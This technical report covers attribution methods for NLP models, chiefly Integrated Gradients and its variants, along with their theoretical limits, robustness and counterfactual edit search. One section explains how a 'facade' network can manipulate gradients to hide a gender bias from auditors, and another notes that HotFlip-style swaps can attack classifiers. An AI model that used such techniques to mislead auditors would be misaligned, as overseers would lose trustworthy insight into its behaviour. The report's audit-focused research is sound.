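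The **unknown token** signals that a rare word is present, so it doesn't represent an absence either. Many current tokenisers can split any string into small pieces and never need it. The **average embedding** avoids favouring any one token, but the model has never received it as an input. Aghababaei and colleagues define theirs as the mean of all RoBERTa's input embeddings. In the toy model, the average of n = −1 and n = 1 is 0, which represents half a negation.

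### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, a method from 2021, replaces the single baseline with texts sampled from a dataset D, usually the training data, and averages their IG scores:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\big]$$

By completeness, these scores add up to the model's output for the text minus its average output over the sample. For "not good", the toy model has six possible baselines, if "long" serves as the neutral word:

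| Baseline | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | −4 | 0 |
| long | −2 | 0 |
| bad | 0 | 0 |
| not good | 0 | 0 |
| not long | 0 | −2 |
| not bad | 0 | −4 |
| Average | −1 | −1 |

The averages match the scores from the baseline (0, 0), although none of the six phrases lies there. They match because the toy model is a simple product and the six phrases are equally common. If the sample contained only the three phrases without "not", the averages would be −2 and 0. Real text contains far more sentences without "not" than with it, so expected gradients would tend to credit "not" for being unusual. That seems reasonable, as long as readers know the scores depend on the sample as well as the model.

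Texts also don't line up as images do. The third words of two reviews need not be related, so expected gradients may compare "film" with "because", and texts of different lengths need padding. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, add that expected gradients takes a lot of computation because it needs many passes through the model. The analyst can instead choose one relevant text as the baseline, such as a counterfactual edit of the input.

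### No words lie between the words

Choosing a real text as the baseline doesn't make the points along the path real texts. A vocabulary is a finite set of perhaps 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a straight line between two of them will almost certainly miss all the rest. Unlike a photograph at half brightness, which is still a photograph, an embedding halfway between a mask and "good" doesn't belong to any word. IG also moves all the words at once, so at the halfway point the whole text consists of such mixtures.

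This matters because IG gets its scores from the slopes at these points. The following model agrees with the toy model on every phrase:

$$F_2 = n \times s + 1.5\,(1 - n^2)\,s$$

In any real phrase, n is either 1 or −1, so the extra term is zero. It is nonzero only for partly negated phrases, which don't exist. With the real phrase (1, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns −2 to "not" and 0 to "good" in the original model, but −4 and +2 in the new one. Both pairs of scores add up to −2, so a completeness check can't detect the difference.

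Two models that behave identically on all text can still get different IG attributions, because implementation invariance applies only to models that agree on every input, including inputs that aren't text. Training fixes a model's outputs at the embeddings of real words, but between those embeddings the outputs depend on how smoothly the network interpolates. Smooth interpolation may do no harm, but how much IG is distorted in practice has to be measured for each model.

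### Discretized IG: stepping near real words

Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed a different path in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021). Their objection to the straight line was that its points don't represent text. Their algorithm builds a separate chain of points from each word to the baseline:

1. Look up the words whose embeddings are nearest to the current one.
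2. Pick one of these neighbours as an anchor. The greedy version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step.
3. Check each number in the anchor's embedding. If it doesn't lie between the current value and the baseline's value, replace it with a value a short way along the straight line to the baseline.
4. Repeat from there for a set number of steps, then finish at the baseline.

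The score is the sum of the slopes at these points, each multiplied by the distance to the next point. The adjustment in step 3 stops the path from doubling back, and so prevents the odd negative scores that doubling back can produce.

But the adjustment also moves the anchors away from real words, so the path only passes near them. Even a path through real words would not produce real sentences, because each word follows its own chain. Halfway along, "not a good film" could have become four loosely related words.

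Aghababaei and colleagues note that Discretized IG keeps completeness but takes a lot of computation because it has to search for neighbouring words. Sanyal and Ren reported gains over IG, but not consistently on RoBERTa, so Aghababaei and colleagues, who work with a RoBERTa model, left the method out of their comparison.

### Sequential IG: moving one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential IG keeps the straight line but moves only one word along it. To score word i, it replaces that word with the mask embedding m and leaves all the others as they are. It then integrates the slopes from this masked text, x⁽ⁱ⁾, back to the original text x:

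$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - m_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^{(i)} + \alpha(x - x^{(i)})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

Here j runs over the numbers in the word's embedding. Adding over j gives the word's score, and Sequential IG then normalises the scores across the text. It needs a separate integral for every word, so a 20-word text takes roughly 20 times as long as with IG. But it keeps the rest of the sentence intact while one word's embedding moves from the baseline to its actual value.

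The score before normalisation has a simple meaning. Only word i moves, so by completeness its numbers account for the whole change in output along the path:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

A word's score is therefore exactly how much the output drops when only that word is masked. An older method called occlusion measures this drop directly, with one extra forward pass per word. Sequential IG takes dozens of forward and backward passes to approximate it. The score depends only on the two ends of the path, so the strange points between them affect only how the score is divided among the numbers in the word's embedding, which readers rarely see.

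The scores also need not add up to the total change. In the toy model, with zero as the mask, masking either "not" or "good" raises the output from −2 to 0, so each word scores −2. The two scores sum to −4, but masking both words changes the output by only 2. The sum is too large when words have their effect only in combination, and too small when they duplicate each other. For example, if a review says both "awful" and "terrible", and either is enough for the model, masking just one changes nothing, so both score 0.

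This is a drawback for dividing up the output, but not for finding out what happens if a word goes missing. Sequential IG does the latter, which is closer to the purpose of a counterfactual explanation.

Enguehard tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, against IG, Discretized IG and three other attribution methods, and reported improvements. But some tests measured how much the prediction changed when words were masked, and the method should do well on these because its scores are the effects of masking single words.

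The gains did not carry over reliably to generative models. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared ten attribution methods on six models with half a billion to nine billion parameters. On average, Sequential IG scored lower than IG on two of the three tasks and higher on the third, and Occlusion beat Sequential IG on all three. Occlusion and Sequential IG would have produced the same attribution scores, up to numerical error, if both had used signed sums, the same output and the same replacement for a missing word. The difference between them must come from details like these, so it isn't evidence that either idea is better.

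### Does the path fail in large language models?

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, argue that IG performs poorly on large language models because much of its path lies far from anything in the training data. In their example, Meta's Llama 3.2 predicts the word "liberal". When they scored each token in the input by the length of its gradient at the actual text, "Columbia" stood out. IG with a zero baseline and 20 steps instead attributed most of the influence to the first few tokens.

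To find out why, they looked at the gradients at different points along the path. Close to the baseline, where every embedding is nearly zero, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest positions. Many language models direct much of their attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, which researchers call an attention sink. In the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The scores resembled the ones that had picked out "Columbia" only near the actual text. The gradients near the baseline were so large that they dominated the total.

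Normalisation may be part of the reason. Llama rescales the vectors that enter each layer to a standard length. As a simplified picture, take a function that depends only on an embedding's direction:

$$h(x) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

Halving x leaves h unchanged but doubles the slopes of h, since the same small step now turns the vector twice as far. On the line from zero to (3, 4), the slopes at fraction α are 0.128/α and −0.096/α. They grow without limit near the baseline, although h is 0.6 all along the line. With 20 steps, the first step contributes 28% of the length of the summed vector. This effect would be weaker in a real model, which also passes on the embedding without rescaling it and adds a small constant that limits the slopes.

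In this example, the signed sum works much better than the length. Multiplying the slopes by 3 and 4 gives 0.384/α and −0.384/α, which cancel exactly, so IG with signed sums would correctly show no change along the path. Liu and colleagues used the L2 norm, which doesn't allow this cancellation, so their result may overstate the problem for signed scores.

The "Columbia" example also assumes that "Columbia" should matter most, which is a judgement about plausibility. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. On six models and two datasets, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The most informative comparison is between IG and gradient times input, which differ only in whether they average the gradients along the path. IG did clearly worse in six of the twelve settings, better in one, and within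 0.01 of gradient times input in the other five. When the researchers used padding embeddings instead of zero vectors, IG was clearly worse only in the four settings with Llama models and about level in the other eight.

The path seems to make token rankings much worse in Llama models but makes almost no difference in Qwen models. This suggests that with a zero baseline, averaging along the path rarely improves the rankings, even though it takes 20 times as much computation. That is a narrower conclusion than saying IG performs poorly on large language models.

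Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take a more favourable view of IG, but for a different kind of model. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in masked tokens and can fill in several at a time. They use the mask embedding as the IG baseline. They argue that the model has learned in training that a mask means "no information at this position", so the path runs through states it has learned to handle. They agree that ordinary next-token models have no such baseline, so their position is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues.

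Their argument works well for the baseline. For each block, training draws a random probability between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability. The training data therefore includes both blocks with almost no masks and blocks that are almost all masks, which BERT's training data doesn't.

The argument is much weaker for the path. Training hides whole tokens, so the model sees "good" or a mask but never a point between them. There is a link between the two. If each token stays visible with probability α, the average of the resulting embeddings is

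$$\alpha\, x_i + (1 - \alpha)\, m$$

which is exactly the point that IG uses at α. But the model never receives the average. It receives texts in which some words are fully there and others are fully hidden, and a nonlinear model may respond quite differently to their average. Measuring the effect of revealing a token in those randomly masked texts, and averaging over α, would give the Shapley value with the mask as the baseline. That uses only states of the kind that training covers. A model like Steerling therefore supports Shapley values better than it supports IG.

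Madsen and colleagues require attributions to rely only on input changes that the model was trained to handle. Replacing a token with a mask meets this requirement, but using an embedding partway between the token and the mask does not. Their formula describes the path of a single token and doesn't specify whether the other tokens move with it. If the others stay fixed, the method is Sequential IG without the normalisation. Each score then equals the effect of masking that token, which is how the paper defines input attribution, so the path is harmless but unnecessary.

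Some developers feed blended embeddings to diffusion models. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) describes soft-masking, which mixes the mask embedding with the embeddings of the model's best guesses for a masked position. Training a model on such blends could bring points like those on IG's path within the range of inputs it normally handles.

### Newer paths, mostly untested on text

Path-sampled IG, the method of Kamalov and colleagues, draws its baselines from the line between an initial baseline and the input, and averages the resulting IG scores. They prove that this is the same as ordinary IG with a weight on each slope. If the baselines are spread evenly along the line, the weight is simply α:

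$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Slopes near the baseline get little weight, which is attractive given what Liu and colleagues found there. But completeness no longer holds, because the scores add up to the output minus the average output along the path. For "not good" with a zero baseline, each word scores −2/3, so the total is −4/3 instead of −2.

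Kamalov and colleagues also show that random noise in the slopes causes only a third as much variance in the scores as it does with ordinary IG, and they confirmed this on three functions of three variables. But the weights average ½, so the scores shrink too. For a linear function, the scores halve while their standard deviation falls only to 58% of its value under ordinary IG, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. Under the paper's assumptions about noise, equal weights are the best choice for a linear function. The case for weighting by α would have to be that slopes near the baseline are misleading, and tests on simple functions with added noise can't show that for text.

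*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) removes the need to choose an input baseline. It defines "no information" as an output that gives every class the same probability. The algorithm starts from the original input and changes it step by step so that the model's prediction moves towards this uniform distribution. The predictions follow the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. The algorithm then computes attributions by integrating gradients along the input's path. These attributions sum to the change in output between the original input and the point where the algorithm stopped.

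Martino and Tschiatschek tested the method on six image classifiers, where it most clearly improved how well the sizes of the scores matched changes in the model's confidence. They state that uses beyond these image models need their own validation, and the method relies on keeping neighbouring pixels similar, which has no obvious equivalent for words. On text, the path would still pass through embeddings that belong to no word, and its endpoint would probably be one of them. The even distribution is also a strange reference for a model that predicts the next token. Without any context, a good language model gives "the" a much higher probability than "zygote", so an output that gives them equal probability doesn't represent a lack of information about the text.

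## What can go wrong with Integrated Gradients even with a sensible baseline?

Consider two models that each take a single number z:

$$f(z) = z \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(z) = 3z - 2z^2$$

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline z = 0 and 1 at the input z = 1. Because z is the only input number, completeness requires IG to give it a score of 1 in both models. Yet increasing z slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. The slope of g is 3 − 4z, so g peaks at z = 0.75 and has a slope of −1 at the input.

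Zero is a perfectly sensible baseline for both models. The trouble is that a score of 1 is compatible with any slope at the input. For any number c, the function

$$h(z) = z + (c - 1)\,z(z - 1)$$

also goes from 0 to 1 and has slope c at z = 1. Setting c to 1 gives f, and setting it to −1 gives g.

Larger changes are no easier to predict from IG scores. In the toy model F = n × s, IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives "not" and "good" a score of −1 each. Deleting "not" or swapping "good" for "bad" raises the model's output by 4, while swapping "good" for a neutral word raises it by 2. The two scores are not enough to work out any of these increases.

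Defenders of IG reasonably reply that it was never meant to predict the effects of edits. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, because the score is the amount a feature contributed to the change in output between the baseline and the input. By that definition, 1 is the right score for both f and g. But people who see a highlighted word in a review often assume that changing the word would change the model's answer, and the highlighting doesn't show them the baseline.

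### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about this problem in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test, in which someone uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model, for example that slightly increasing a feature would raise the output, or that it would not.

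Such a test's sensitivity is how often it returns yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is how often it returns no when no is correct. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These add up to 1, as they do for any other rate of guessing. The theorems show that if a method is complete and linear, no rule for interpreting its scores can guarantee a total above 1 across all the models under consideration. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* names IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, as examples of such methods.

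The result also assumes that the models are varied enough that a model's behaviour near the input reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie outside the region the question is about, since otherwise completeness would reveal something about that region.

A small example shows why these assumptions are enough to defeat IG. Start with z₁ + z₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), so that each feature scores 1. Now add an extra term:

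$$F_k = z_1 + z_2 + 2k\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z_1)\big]$$

The extra term is zero whenever both features are above ½, so the model behaves exactly as before around the input. The term is also zero at the baseline, but it changes the slopes in between, so the IG scores become 1 + k and 1 − k. With k = 2 they are 3 and −1, even though both features raise the output equally near the input. Since k can be any number, we can't tell from the scores what a small change to the input would do.

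This is a worst case, and IG may be much more reliable on a network trained in the ordinary way. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for simple polynomials, the sign can be wrong 25% to 50% of the time. Their experiments used tabular data and images, so they don't show how often IG misleads people about language models.

There are several ways to avoid the theorems' limits. One is to restrict the models. If a model is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's IG score by the distance it moved from the baseline gives the effect per unit of any further change. Another is to use a method that isn't complete, such as the plain gradient at the input, which correctly gives 1 for f and −1 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed on questions about small changes where IG fails. This result is less helpful for text, because even the smallest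 edit replaces one embedding with another some distance away.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as overly restrictive and keeps only the linearity axiom. It builds attributions up from very simple functions whose explanation seems uncontroversial. But without completeness, the scores no longer have to add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and that guarantee was the best defence of IG.

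Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, running the model on a review with "good" changed to "fine" shows how that edit affects the output. This takes one forward pass and answers a question that IG doesn't. It is hard to know which edits to try, however. A 20-token review and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow about a million single-token swaps, so direct queries work best when someone already has a particular question in mind.

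### Joint effects end up in single words

IG also hides whether words affected the output separately or together. Compare the toy model with one that only adds:

$$A = n - \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

For "not good", where n = −1 and s = 2, both models output −2, and IG with a zero baseline gives each word −1 in both. But "good" lowers the additive model's output in every phrase, while it lowers the toy model's output only after "not". Deleting "not" raises the toy model's output to 2 and the additive model's only to 0.

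Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed Integrated Hessians to recover this information. A word's IG score is itself a function of the whole input, so one can apply IG to the score and ask how much each other word contributed to it. For two different input numbers i and j, this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

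The second derivative measures how much the slope for i changes as j changes. It is zero in a model that only adds up a separate effect for each feature. A feature's "main effect", Γᵢᵢ, is what remains of its IG score after subtracting all its interactions. All the entries sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so Integrated Hessians has its own version of completeness.

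| Quantity for "not good" | Toy model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each word | −1 | −1 |
| Main effect of each word | −½ | −1 |
| Interaction, which counts twice | −½ | 0 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The interaction counts twice because it appears once in the score of each word. It correctly separates the two models. The main effects are harder to interpret, because changing only one number from the baseline (0, 0) has no effect at all in the toy model. Everything there comes from the combination, yet Integrated Hessians assigns half of the −2 to the words individually. A direct comparison avoids this:

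$$F(-1, 2) - F(-1, 0) - F(0, 2) + F(0, 0) = -2$$

This takes only four runs of the model, although it does require choosing a pair of words first.

Interactions can also cancel an attribution completely. Janizek and colleagues use a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on and a low output otherwise. If the baseline has both features off, IG gives each feature a score of zero when both are on, just as it does when both are off. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction when both are on, which shows that each feature would have raised the output without the other.

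The same paper applies the method to "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In another review, "painfully" had a negative attribution but a positive interaction with "funny".

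The explanations in these examples match what a reader would expect, but they cover only a handful of sentences. The numerical tests used simulated data, where Janizek and colleagues knew the true interactions. In one test, they generated labels from 20 interactions among ten features, and Integrated Hessians was among the best methods at finding the largest interactions. This is good evidence that the method detects pairwise interactions, but it doesn't show that the main effects measure what each feature does on its own.

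The method also has practical limits. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation after training, so they explain a slightly different model. The number of feature pairs also grows with the square of the number of features, a problem that *SmoothHess* (2023) describes as common to all methods for interaction effects. A 20-word review has 190 pairs of words, but a 1,000-word document has nearly 500,000.

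Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among three or more features. If a model multiplies three features together and all three go from 0 to 1, Integrated Hessians gives each of the nine entries in its table a value of 1/9. The table doesn't show that all three features are needed at once.

In fairness to IG, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method, never claimed that it covers interactions. The mistake is to read each word's score as the effect that word would have had alone.

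### Changing the gradients but not the answers

A developer with something to hide from an auditor could manipulate a model's gradients, as Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small "facade" network to have large gradients on irrelevant words while giving nearly the same score to every label. They then merged it with a normal BERT classifier by adding the two networks' outputs. The merged model made the same predictions as the original on 98% to 99% of the examples they compared, but its largest gradients were on the first word or on common words such as "the".

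How can a network have steep gradients and hardly affect the output? A fast, tiny ripple does it:

$$r(x) = 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

Adding the ripple r to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, but can change its slope by as much as 10. At x = 1, the slope changes by about 5.6. IG averages the slope between the baseline and the input, so the ripple's ups and downs largely cancel, and with a baseline of 0 it adds only 0.008 to the exact IG score.

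Wang and colleagues tested IG alongside plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. IG was the most resistant of the three to manipulation, and their basic method barely affected it in most cases. They attribute this to IG's implementation invariance, since the original and merged models compute almost the same function.

However, a stronger version of the manipulation did affect IG. The researchers first fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, so that the facade's gradients would dominate. IG then often gave its highest score to the targeted words in film reviews, but its results changed little on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

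A developer who wanted to target IG specifically could add a term that is zero for every real phrase, like the one in the previous section, and a completeness check would not reveal it.

Using too few steps can make the problem worse. With ten equally spaced steps, the formula from earlier in the report gives the ripple a score of about −1.7 instead of 0.008. A completeness check would reveal that error. Wang and colleagues used ten steps, but they report that changing the number made little difference, so having too few steps is probably not the main reason their manipulation worked.

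The most worrying example was a classifier that used gender to help decide whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician. The facade hid this bias by shifting the attributions from plain gradients and SmoothGrad away from words such as "he" and "her", but IG still showed it. This supports using IG over plain gradients in an audit, though one test can't show that IG would resist a manipulation designed against it.

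Wang and colleagues built these models to mislead, and their results don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. That is reassuring for developers studying their own models, but not for outside auditors. Wang and colleagues recommend using several very different methods, including ones that don't rely on gradients. One such test would be to swap "he" for "she" and check whether the prediction changes, and the facade would have little effect on the result.

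### Do the scores survive a paraphrase?

One might expect two sentences with nearly the same meaning and the same label to get similar explanations. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, tested this for IG with 872 film-review sentences and a 94%-accurate RoBERTa classifier. They searched for small edits that kept the predicted label but changed the attributions as much as possible, usually limiting the search to 30% of the words. They measured the change mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

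| Type of edit | Average number of words changed | Sentences whose attributions changed substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

These are worst-case figures because the search looked for edits that would change the explanation. Ordinary paraphrases should change it less. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) found that, on five datasets, a deliberate search changed explanations more than random substitutions did. Atmakuri and colleagues also found that deleting one low-scoring word changed the attributions substantially in only 7% of sentences.

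The misspelling result is the largest but the least convincing. The researchers misspelled the highest-scoring word, turning "astounding" into "astoumding", for example. If the model no longer recognises the word and relies on others instead, a faithful explanation should change. The model's confidence can also fall sharply even when its label stays the same. The synonym result is better evidence of a problem, although some substitutions may also have changed what the model relied on.

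*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warns that common evaluations of attribution methods rest on faulty inferences and produce unfair comparisons. One such inference is that a changed explanation is always a bad one. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) improves the measurement by comparing the change in attributions with how noticeable the edit is, but this still doesn't show whether the model's behaviour also changed.

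Some instability is also unavoidable in an explanation that gives people advice. Suppose a system outputs yes when a person's number is below −1 or above 1. Someone at −0.01 gets to a yes fastest by lowering the number, and someone at 0.01 by raising it, so correct advice has to reverse between two almost identical cases.

### Do they survive retraining or a different tokeniser?

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared text classifiers that made the same predictions and differed only in the random starting point of their training, and found that attribution methods ranked the words differently. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) fine-tuned ten BERT models on the same film-review sentences. Attributions from gradient-based methods agreed less across the ten models than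 those from their own method, ALTI, which tracks how information from each token mixes through the layers. They ran IG with mask tokens as the baseline and 100 steps, so a poor baseline is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Greater agreement is not necessarily better, since a method that scored words by their length would agree perfectly across all ten models without explaining any of them. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found that conclusions about which explanations are faithful can vary substantially with the criterion used.

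The models themselves may also differ. Suppose "dull" and "overlong" always appear together in the training reviews. One training run may produce a model that relies on "dull", and another a model that relies on "overlong". Their IG scores should then differ, even though their predictions match on every such review. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (here, ordering every pair of features).

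Disagreement between training runs is no argument against IG when the claim is about one particular model. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses one model's scores to draw conclusions about film reviews in general. They should train several models and treat two words as tied when their order keeps changing from model to model.

Scoring larger units of text can help. *More Than Words* (2021) compared two BERT models trained from different starting points on long film reviews, using SHAP to score whole sentences instead of tokens. In 53% of cases, the two models had exactly the same sentences in their top quarter. Sentence scores were generally more stable than token scores, but they give less detail about what the model responded to.

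There is less evidence on tokenisation. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) used IG to study words with negative prefixes and suffixes, whose tokens don't always match their meaningful parts. The examples suggest that models can combine the relevant tokens and still reach the right answer, but they don't show how much the IG scores change when the same word is split differently.

Part of the effect comes from how analysts combine token scores. If a word's single token scores 0.6, and another tokeniser splits the word into two tokens that score 0.3 each, the sum is still 0.6 but the average is 0.3. Atmakuri and colleagues averaged token scores to get word scores, which can make a word seem less important merely because it has more tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that lets analysts choose words, phrases or sentences as the units of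 attribution. Adding up IG scores within these units can't remove any real difference in how a model responds to the different tokens.

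## How are counterfactual edits to text generated?

Deleting "not" changes the toy model's score for "not good" from −2 to +2, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". The two edits are equally close to the original if distance is the number of words changed. Someone who sees only the first edit will probably attribute the negative label to "not", while someone who sees only the second will probably attribute it to "good". Both words matter, but a search that stops at the first successful edit identifies only one of them.

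The two edits also cancel each other out. Applying both changes "not good" to "bad", which scores −2 again. The effect of an edit therefore depends on what else has changed, so a search can't rate every edit once and then combine the best ones.

### Why not try every edit?

The number of ways to swap exactly r tokens in a text of L tokens is

$$\binom{L}{r}\,(|V|-1)^r$$

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a 20-token review and a vocabulary of 50,000, the million single swaps become 475 billion double swaps and more than 10¹⁷ triple swaps. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 50,000. Insertions and deletions add even more.

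With images, a search can follow the gradient, adjusting pixel values in small steps until the classifier's prediction changes. Text doesn't allow this because words are discrete, with no intermediate values between one word and another.

The edited text also has to read as language, and nearly all of those 10⁹⁴ texts are gibberish. Even a tiny edit can be useless as an explanation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto, and a classifier's label switched from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. The edit exposes a weakness in the classifier but explains little about how it handles ordinary news.

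### HotFlip: estimating every swap at once

HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth trying. Suppose that token b might replace token a at position i. The swap would move the embedding there from e_a to e_b, so the change in the model's loss J is roughly the slope times the distance moved:

$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i}$$

The loss measures how far the output is from a given label, so a swap that greatly raises the loss for the current label is a good candidate. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient of the loss at every position. Estimating the effect of each of the million single swaps then takes only a little arithmetic.

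In the toy model, we can apply the same estimate directly to the score. At "not good", the score's slope in n is 2, and deleting "not" raises n by 2, so the estimated change is +4. The slope in s is −1, and replacing "good" with "bad" lowers s by 4, so the estimated change is also +4. Both estimates are exact because the toy score is linear in each number separately.

Adding the two estimates predicts that making both edits raises the score by 8, but the score doesn't change. HotFlip handles this by computing a new gradient after each swap. Once "not" is gone, the slope in the direction of s is +1, so replacing "good" with "bad" now contributes −4, and the total is correctly 0.

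The estimate can also be wrong for a single swap if the slope changes between the two words. The function g(z) = 3z − 2z² from the previous section has a slope of −1 at z = 1, so the estimated change in output from moving to z = 0 is +1, but the output falls by 1. A bad estimate can make the search miss a good edit, but running the model on the edited text keeps it from producing a false explanation.

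HotFlip uses a beam search to find edits that change several words. In each of up to r rounds, it adds one more swap to each text it has kept, then keeps the b most promising results. This takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. With a beam of ten and up to three swaps, that is about 30 of each. Running the model on every possible swap in every round would take about 30 million forward passes for the 20-token review. HotFlip needs the model's gradients and embeddings, which a company selling access to a classifier may not provide.

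Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip to attack classifiers, not to explain them. An attacker wants to change the classifier's answer without changing the answer people would give. Changing "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie" is useless to an attacker because the label ought to change, but it is a good edit for a counterfactual explanation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words of similar meaning, they could change the classifier's answer with one or two swaps for just 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

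In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) removed such constraints from several attack methods to compare them with their own method for generating counterfactuals. Without the constraints, an attack called BAE failed to change a RoBERTa classifier's answer on 17% of film reviews, down from 69%. Attack methods can therefore do much better at explanation than their original results suggest.

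HotFlip also starts from scratch with every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) addresses this by training a second model on HotFlip's outputs.

### CLOSS: searching among likely words

HotFlip searches the whole vocabulary for replacement tokens, so its edits often read badly. Pope and Fern's method, CLOSS, limits the search to words that a masked language model rates as likely at each position.

CLOSS begins by treating the text's embeddings as ordinary numbers. It changes them to minimise

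$$\mathrm{CE}\big(M(E'),\, y'\big) + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j|$$

where M is the classifier, E′ is the altered set of embeddings and y′ is the target label. The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the classifier's output approaches the target. The second penalises every change, which keeps most of the embeddings close to where they were. This is the same trade-off as in the formula of Wachter and colleagues, and the altered embeddings generally don't belong to any words.

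CLOSS converts back to words with a language-model head, a layer that scores every token in the vocabulary for each position. After each of 30 optimisation steps, it adds the highest-scoring new token for each position to that position's list of candidates, so every list ends up with 30 tokens. Pope and Fern retrain the head beforehand because fine-tuning the classifier changes the internal vectors that the head takes as input.

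CLOSS then estimates how much each candidate helps when combined with others. It keeps only the positions that matter most according to the gradient, makes random combinations of substitutions there, and runs the classifier on them. The value of a substitution q is

$$SV(q) = \text{mean effect of combinations with } q \;-\; \text{mean effect of combinations without } q$$

This is a version of the Shapley value that counts only combinations of one fixed size. Each run of the classifier tests one combination and improves the estimates for all the substitutions in it. At the default settings, CLOSS needs about 300 runs for this step, however long the text is.

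The fixed size of the random combinations is a weakness in principle, because a substitution that works well alone can look useless when combined with others. If CLOSS may change at most 15% of a 60-token review, the limit is nine tokens, and each random combination changes about half that many. The average successful edit changes only about 3% of the tokens, or about two in a review of this length. In the toy model, deleting "not" raises the score by 4 on its own but lowers it by 4 if "good" has already become "bad", so its ordinary Shapley value across these two edits is 0.

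The values still help on real reviews. When Pope and Fern ranked substitutions by gradient instead, the failure rate on the RoBERTa classifier rose from 4.2% to 9.4%, and the share of tokens changed rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. A wider beam search didn't make up for these increases.

In the last step, a beam search uses these values to choose which substitutions to add. CLOSS runs the classifier on each new text and returns the first one that gets the target label.

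On film reviews of up to 100 words, CLOSS ran the RoBERTa classifier 558 times per review on average. A version of HotFlip that Pope and Fern had tuned for this task needed 305 runs and failed on 7.1% of the reviews. On longer reviews, using more runs for the Shapley values reduced the total number of runs because the search finished sooner.

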